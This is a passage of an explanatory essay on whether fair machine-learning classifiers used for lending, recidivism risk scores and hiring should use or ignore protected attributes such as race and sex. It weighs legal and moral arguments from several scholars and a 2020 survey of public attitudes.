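Other arguments for blindness are about consequences, such as stigma. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) reports that individual Supreme Court Justices have worried that racial classifications demean people and keep racial hostility alive. The results of a correction can also feed prejudice. Before any correction, the lender's borrowers repay 79% of the time in group 1 and 72% in group 0. With separate cut-offs that produce exact parity, the figures are 90% and 72%, and anyone who sees them might conclude that group 0 is full of bad risks. But this is an argument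 against parity more than against using the attribute, because the best blind rule for parity gives repayment rates of 85% and 63%, an even wider gap.

A second worry is that using racial categories entrenches them. If each group has its own cut-off, every applicant needs an official race, and that label can decide whether she gets a loan. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to answer this. Even if a perfectly just society would ignore race, an unjust society may not get closer to that ideal by ignoring race now, when people have already sorted and treated each other by race. Whether blind or race-conscious policies bring a society closer to the ideal is an empirical question, which this reply doesn't settle.

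The third worry is that the data will be misused. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans that helped the army plan their removal. A bank that records race in order to help minority borrowers could use the same records to exclude them. This is a good reason to restrict who holds the data, for instance by leaving it with a third party. It is a weaker reason to insist on blind decisions because, as Kim notes, a hostile developer could use race in training to find close proxies for it and then reject people by the proxies. That would be harder to spot than a separate cut-off for each race.

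### The case for using the attribute

Law professor Deborah Hellman gives several examples of features whose meaning depends on group. In one, which *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) takes from Kroll and colleagues, a social network looks for fake profiles by checking for unusual names. People of European descent mostly share a small stock of names, so a unique name is suspicious. Some Native American cultures value unique names, so a unique name from one of those cultures doesn't suggest a fake profile. An attribute-blind rule treats the two names identically and flags real people whose names are normal in their culture.

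In cases like this, treating people identically misreads the evidence, and a person harmed by it can object, as an individual, that the organisation ignored something relevant about her. The premise that people deserve to be judged as individuals is then a reason to use the attribute.

It is less clear how often this happens. Hellman and Kim both use a hypothetical example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in which unstable housing predicts reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to their own risk model for Broward County, the model became no more accurate. The evidence for using sex in recidivism scores is much better.

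The other main argument is that ignoring the attribute leaves unjust gaps in place. Stanford HAI describes a CV-screening model at Amazon that marked down applications mentioning women's colleges, because the company had hired few engineers from them. Amazon's past hiring decisions were a poor guide to who would do the job well. Hellman is also concerned with cases where the prediction is correct. Suppose people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board makes no factual error, but it harms them further because someone else wronged them. She calls this "compounding injustice". If group 0 has lower savings because employers used to underpay its members, the lender compounds that injustice when it refuses applicants with low savings.

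This gives the lender a reason to care about the gap, but it doesn't show that the lender should be the one to close it, or that group 1's middle savers should lose out as a result. Fazelpour and Lipton make this point with the example of American universities, where both Asian and white students are over-represented compared with Black students, and Asian students compared with white ones. Demographic parity treats these gaps alike. But discrimination helped produce the gap between white and Black students, while Asian students are ahead of white students despite discrimination against them. Whether a gap should be corrected, and by whom, depends on how it arose, which can't be learned from acceptance rates.

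Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that relying on predictive algorithms is procedurally unjust where the background conditions are structurally unjust. This objection would apply to both attribute-blind and attribute-aware rules, so choosing better inputs would not be enough to answer it.

### Anticlassification and antisubordination

The dispute over classifiers largely repeats a decades-old argument among American lawyers about what discrimination law is for. On the *anticlassification* view, it is wrong to sort people by race or sex at all. On the *antisubordination* view, it is wrong to keep a disadvantaged group down, so a policy can be discriminatory without mentioning race, and a policy that uses race can be fine. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a university that gives applicants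 from under-represented minorities 20 extra points. This policy clearly classifies by race, but its purpose and effect are to reduce inequality. Racial segregation in schools is wrong on both views, which is one reason the law could go a long time without choosing between them.

Justice Clarence Thomas has defended anticlassification from the bench, writing that government must treat citizens as individuals and not as members of racial groups. Nyarko and colleagues also cite several criminal law scholars, including Bernard Harcourt, Sonja Starr and Michael Tonry, for the view that it is immoral to base such decisions on group membership. For the opposing view, they cite Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, who want the courts to revive antisubordination.

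Several of the best-known critics of blindness belong to neither camp. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel reject anticlassification because fair risk assessment often has to consider protected attributes. Their argument is about accuracy and doesn't support using separate cut-offs to close a gap. Hellman and Kim argue that some uses of race aren't discrimination even under current American law, which leans towards anticlassification.

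Hellman argues that an algorithm may use race to decide which other features count, but not to set a different cut-off for each race. She bases this on two kinds of case in which lower courts have tolerated racial categories. The census may ask about race, because collecting information affects people only indirectly. Police may also search for a man of a particular race if a victim described him that way, because they are generalising about the reliability of witnesses, whereas officers who stop more Black men because they think Black men commit more crime are generalising about a race. She argues that using housing records only for white defendants is likewise a generalisation about housing rather than race.

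The police case is a weak basis for a moral argument. In Oneonta, New York, officers responded to one victim's description by seeking out the town's Black residents. A court found no racial classification, but the people the police stopped might well disagree. Hellman herself warns that the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on either example.

Kim draws her line between awareness of race and mechanical use of it. A model that uses race alongside many other features, to weight each one correctly, needn't consistently favour any group, since it can raise some white applicants' chances and lower others'. She thinks a model built to hit a fixed racial proportion is probably unlawful. American hiring law can be stricter than either of them would like. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, Bent (2020) imagines a city whose data suggest weighting the written part of a promotion exam at 75% for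 white candidates and 25% for everyone else. He concludes that this would be illegal, however good the city's reasons.

### A recidivism score that ignores sex

The court that ignores sex overstates the risk posed by women with long criminal records by 20 points, and labels them high risk. A strict anticlassificationist, who objects to any use of sex, has to accept this error. Nyarko and colleagues think the antisubordination view favours using sex, because doing so would keep fewer women in jail.

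But women may not be the subordinated group in a criminal court. Men are 80% of the defendants in the example, and adding sex raises men's risk scores, including those of men from the minorities that police arrest most. The better argument is that a court shouldn't detain an individual woman on a risk estimate it knows is too high. This argument doesn't depend on which group is subordinated, and it applies equally to men wherever a blind score overstates their risk.

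The case is awkward for Hellman's distinction. Real scores such as the PCRA already rank women well and mainly need a different conversion to probability. Take a model that adds w₀ to the score of everyone in group 1 and has a single cut-off t. Its rule is

w·x + b + w₀a > t, which is the same as w·x + b > t − w₀a.

The right-hand version is a blind score with a separate cut-off for each group. So under her distinction, using sex for the best-documented reason seems to be forbidden, though her article deals with race and she says that sex would need a somewhat different analysis. Whether w₀ is legitimate or suspect depends on where it came from. An analyst can estimate it from how often people reoffended or choose it to produce a particular gap, and the formula looks the same either way.

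### Separate lending cut-offs

The lender cannot justify the separate cut-offs on grounds of accuracy, because η is the same for both groups at every level of savings. The cut-offs are wrong under anticlassification, and Hellman and Kim would probably condemn them too.

Whether antisubordination supports using race to reach demographic parity depends a lot on the details. The cheapest way to reach parity refuses all 450 of group 1's middle savers and gives nobody in group 0 an extra loan. It is hard to see whom this helps. Accepting 450 of group 0's low savers would also close the gap, but 315 of them would default and might end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. The antisubordination view also isn't symmetrical between groups. If group 0 had lower savings but had never suffered discrimination, there would be no subordination to correct, even though every number in the example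 would be the same. Someone who holds this view should therefore be suspicious of demographic parity as a target, even if they accept the use of race.

A group can also gain overall while some of its members are treated unfairly. Aziz Huq, a law professor, would judge a criminal justice tool by whether a minority as a whole gains more than it loses. Hellman objects with a hypothetical exam that underrates well-prepared men. Unprepared men who never took it benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who did take it. By the same reasoning, 110 extra loans for group 0 under the blind parity rule wouldn't answer the complaint of the 90 people in group 0 who lose theirs.

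### A blind rule that rewards long hair

The blind model in Lipton and colleagues' simulation equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair, which disadvantaged some experienced women with short hair. Anticlassification permits this rule if it means only that sex must not be an input, which should worry anyone who holds the view in that form. A version that also covers the developer's reasons for choosing a rule would prohibit this one, since nobody would give hair any weight except to raise the number of women hired.

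The rule helps women as a group, so it has some merit on the antisubordination view, but it helps those who look the way people expect women to look. Fazelpour and Lipton describe the same problem in admissions to a computer science programme, where a blind model could favour applicants interested in human–computer interaction, which more women have historically chosen, over those interested in machine learning. Women in the most male-dominated fields would then be less likely to get in, and future applicants would have a reason to avoid those fields.

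Another, simpler objection is that hair length has nothing to do with the job, and rejecting an experienced applicant because of it wrongs her regardless of how anyone else is affected. This rule seems the hardest of the three to defend, yet checking the model's inputs would reveal no problem.

### Is blind training unequal treatment in disguise?

Xiang (2022) notes that most techniques for reducing algorithmic bias use protected attributes or proxies for them. If acting on a proxy is as bad as acting on the attribute, blind training has no moral advantage over separate cut-offs. The argument for this is that a model trained for parity infers each person's group, that the inference changes decisions, and that treating people by their inferred group is treating them by group.

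Whether the model infers anyone's group depends on the data. The networks that Lohaus and colleagues trained on photographs encoded sex so clearly that a simple model could recover it with 98% accuracy. The lender can guess an applicant's group from region and be right 80% of the time. But in the example where group 1 makes up 52% of the good risks, a blind lender refuses half of the good risks to narrow the gap, even though its best guess about any applicant's group is hardly better than chance. That lender is acting on a correlation, and it is hard to call that an inference about the applicant.

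The claim that the inference changes decisions needs a baseline. Kim argues that there is no single correct model that the developers would have built if they had ignored race, because they would still have had to choose the data, the features and the type of model. She cites work by Black and Fredrikson in which removing one person from the training data changed other people's results surprisingly often. A rejected applicant therefore can't easily show that she would have got the job otherwise. Kim's argument is a strong reply to an individual's complaint but a weaker one to a complaint about the whole system. When Lohaus and colleagues switched the inferred sex in their imitation of the network, up to 30% of decisions changed. Retraining changed only about 7%, so noise doesn't explain the difference.

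The remaining step is to show that using someone's inferred group is equivalent to using their actual group. Lohaus and colleagues point out that it makes no legal difference whether a decision-maker learns someone's sex from a form or a photograph. The same seems to hold in ordinary moral judgment. An employer who mistakes a man for a woman and rejects him for that reason has still discriminated by sex.

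One reply is that a blind rule always gives applicants with the same features the same decision. The lender refuses a middle saver in the north whichever group she belongs to, whereas separate cut-offs can give different decisions to two applicants who differ only in race. But redlining also treats applicants with the same features alike, since a bank that refuses everyone in a Black neighbourhood refuses its white residents too, so this property can't be enough to make a rule acceptable.

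Kim and Hellman have a better reply. They distinguish choosing a rule with groups in mind from using a person's group to decide their case. A school board may pick the site of a new school because it will draw pupils of different races, without considering any child's race in admissions. An employer may discover that supervisors underrate Black staff and drop the supervisors' ratings from the training data. The white employees who benefited from those ratings lose an advantage to which they had no claim.

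This applies better to some kinds of blind training than to others. The employer can justify removing the ratings without mentioning the racial balance it wants, because the ratings were wrong. The lender has no similar justification for treating northerners more strictly, because they are as likely to repay as other applicants with the same savings. Their only relevant difference is that most of them belong to group 1. Kim considers the law unsettled on methods that automatically remove or adjust features until a gap disappears, and thinks a developer is safer the more she can give substantive reasons for each change.

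The last reply is about intent. In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, Hellman distinguishes two bans in American constitutional law, one on treating people differently by race and one on government intending to harm a racial group. Redlining by neighbourhood breaks the second. A neutral rule adopted to include more people seems to break neither. Lohaus and colleagues describe Bent as taking the opposite view of intent, that combining racial data with a fairness constraint, even if only in training, expresses an intention to treat the races differently.

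Intent separates redlining from most attempts at correction, but it gives the lender only a limited defense. American courts ask whether an official chose a policy *because of* its bad effect on a group or in spite of it. With a permitted gap of 12 points, the blind lender refuses all the middle savers in the north and gives nobody a new loan. These refusals narrow the gap only because they fall mainly on group 1, so the lender can't call the harm a side effect. If it accepted more low savers in the south instead, it could honestly say that it meant to help group 0. A correction that levels down is therefore harder to defend on grounds of intent than one that levels up, whether or not the classifier sees the attribute.

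Lohaus and colleagues suggest one more defence. A court looking for unequal treatment compares people who are "similarly situated", and two people with the same uncorrected score may not be similar if the score came from biased records. If reviewers unfairly turned away women in the past, a woman is better qualified than a man with the same predicted chances, and moving her up corrects a mistake. Lohaus and colleagues expect this defence to work only in narrow circumstances, and the lender can't use it because its estimates are right.

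The argument from disguise therefore refutes the view that a rule is innocent because race isn't among its inputs. It doesn't make blind training and separate cut-offs morally identical, since only separate cut-offs give different answers to people who differ only in race. Lipton and colleagues point out that separate cut-offs also have an advantage, because officials can look at two numbers and argue about them, while the settings that control a blind method are much harder to reason about.

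### What people object to

People can favour blindness on principle or because they expect it to protect disadvantaged groups. Nyarko and colleagues ran an experiment in 2020 to find out which. They surveyed 1,009 American adults, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, then 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers. Respondents read about tools that predict whether a defendant is dangerous to release before trial, and chose between a blind tool and one that uses the defendant's race or, for half the respondents, the defendant's sex.

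Some people got no further information. Others read a short passage in which unnamed experts argue that blindness hurts Black or female defendants. A third set, drawn only from the general public, saw the results of a hypothetical study in which the blind tool released half of each group and the attribute-aware tool released between 30% and 70% of Black or female defendants.

| What respondents read | Race | Sex |
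|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 90% preferred the blind tool, 76% strongly | 65% preferred the blind tool |
| Experts' case against blindness | On average, close to no preference | On average, close to no preference |
| Study in which the aware tool releases fewer Black or female defendants | Almost the same as with no information | Somewhat different from no information |
| Study in which it releases more | More support the more it releases, but less than after the experts' case | More support the more it releases |

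The passage had a similar effect on the public, the computer scientists and the lawyers. Learning that the race-aware tool would release fewer Black defendants hardly changed anyone's answer, which suggests most people had already assumed this. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people treat blindness as a rule of thumb for protecting disadvantaged groups and will drop it when it doesn't protect them.

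The experiment is good evidence that most people's opposition isn't absolute, but it is less clear what they care about instead. The passage on race also told respondents that a blind tool overestimates the risk posed by Black defendants and underestimates the risk posed by white ones, and that this "discriminates on the basis of race". Respondents who came to prefer the race-aware tool often said that it would predict better, and almost none said clearly that they wanted more Black defendants released. In an earlier survey of 100 online workers that Nyarko and colleagues cite, 21% thought it fair to use race, and 42% did if it made predictions more accurate. Outcomes seem to matter as well, because support still rose with release rates in the hypothetical studies, which mentioned only those rates.

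Nyarko and colleagues also asked people to choose between two reasons for blindness: outcomes for Black or female defendants, and treating people as individuals. Only 25% of those given no further information chose outcomes. The passage had a larger effect on people who chose outcomes, but for race it also changed the views of those who chose treating people as individuals.

There are reasons to be cautious about the result. The passage gave one side of the argument, and only about 60 members of the public read each version, so the average could be close to zero even if the public had a modest preference either way. The main survey also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The paper cites another study, which found that people generally preferred a blind algorithm even when it led to unequal accuracy or unequal outcomes.

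Nyarko and colleagues suggest that policymakers build both an attribute-aware and an attribute-blind model, and use the aware one only if the protected group does better under it. Because looser rules could help people hide deliberate discrimination, they would keep blindness as the default and require strong evidence for any exception. In practice, the proposal follows the antisubordination principle, since it treats a benefit to women, but not a benefit to men, as a reason to use sex in the model. They acknowledged that its legality was uncertain. Part of their argument for it relied on the exception for affirmative action in university admissions, which the Supreme Court has since almost entirely eliminated.
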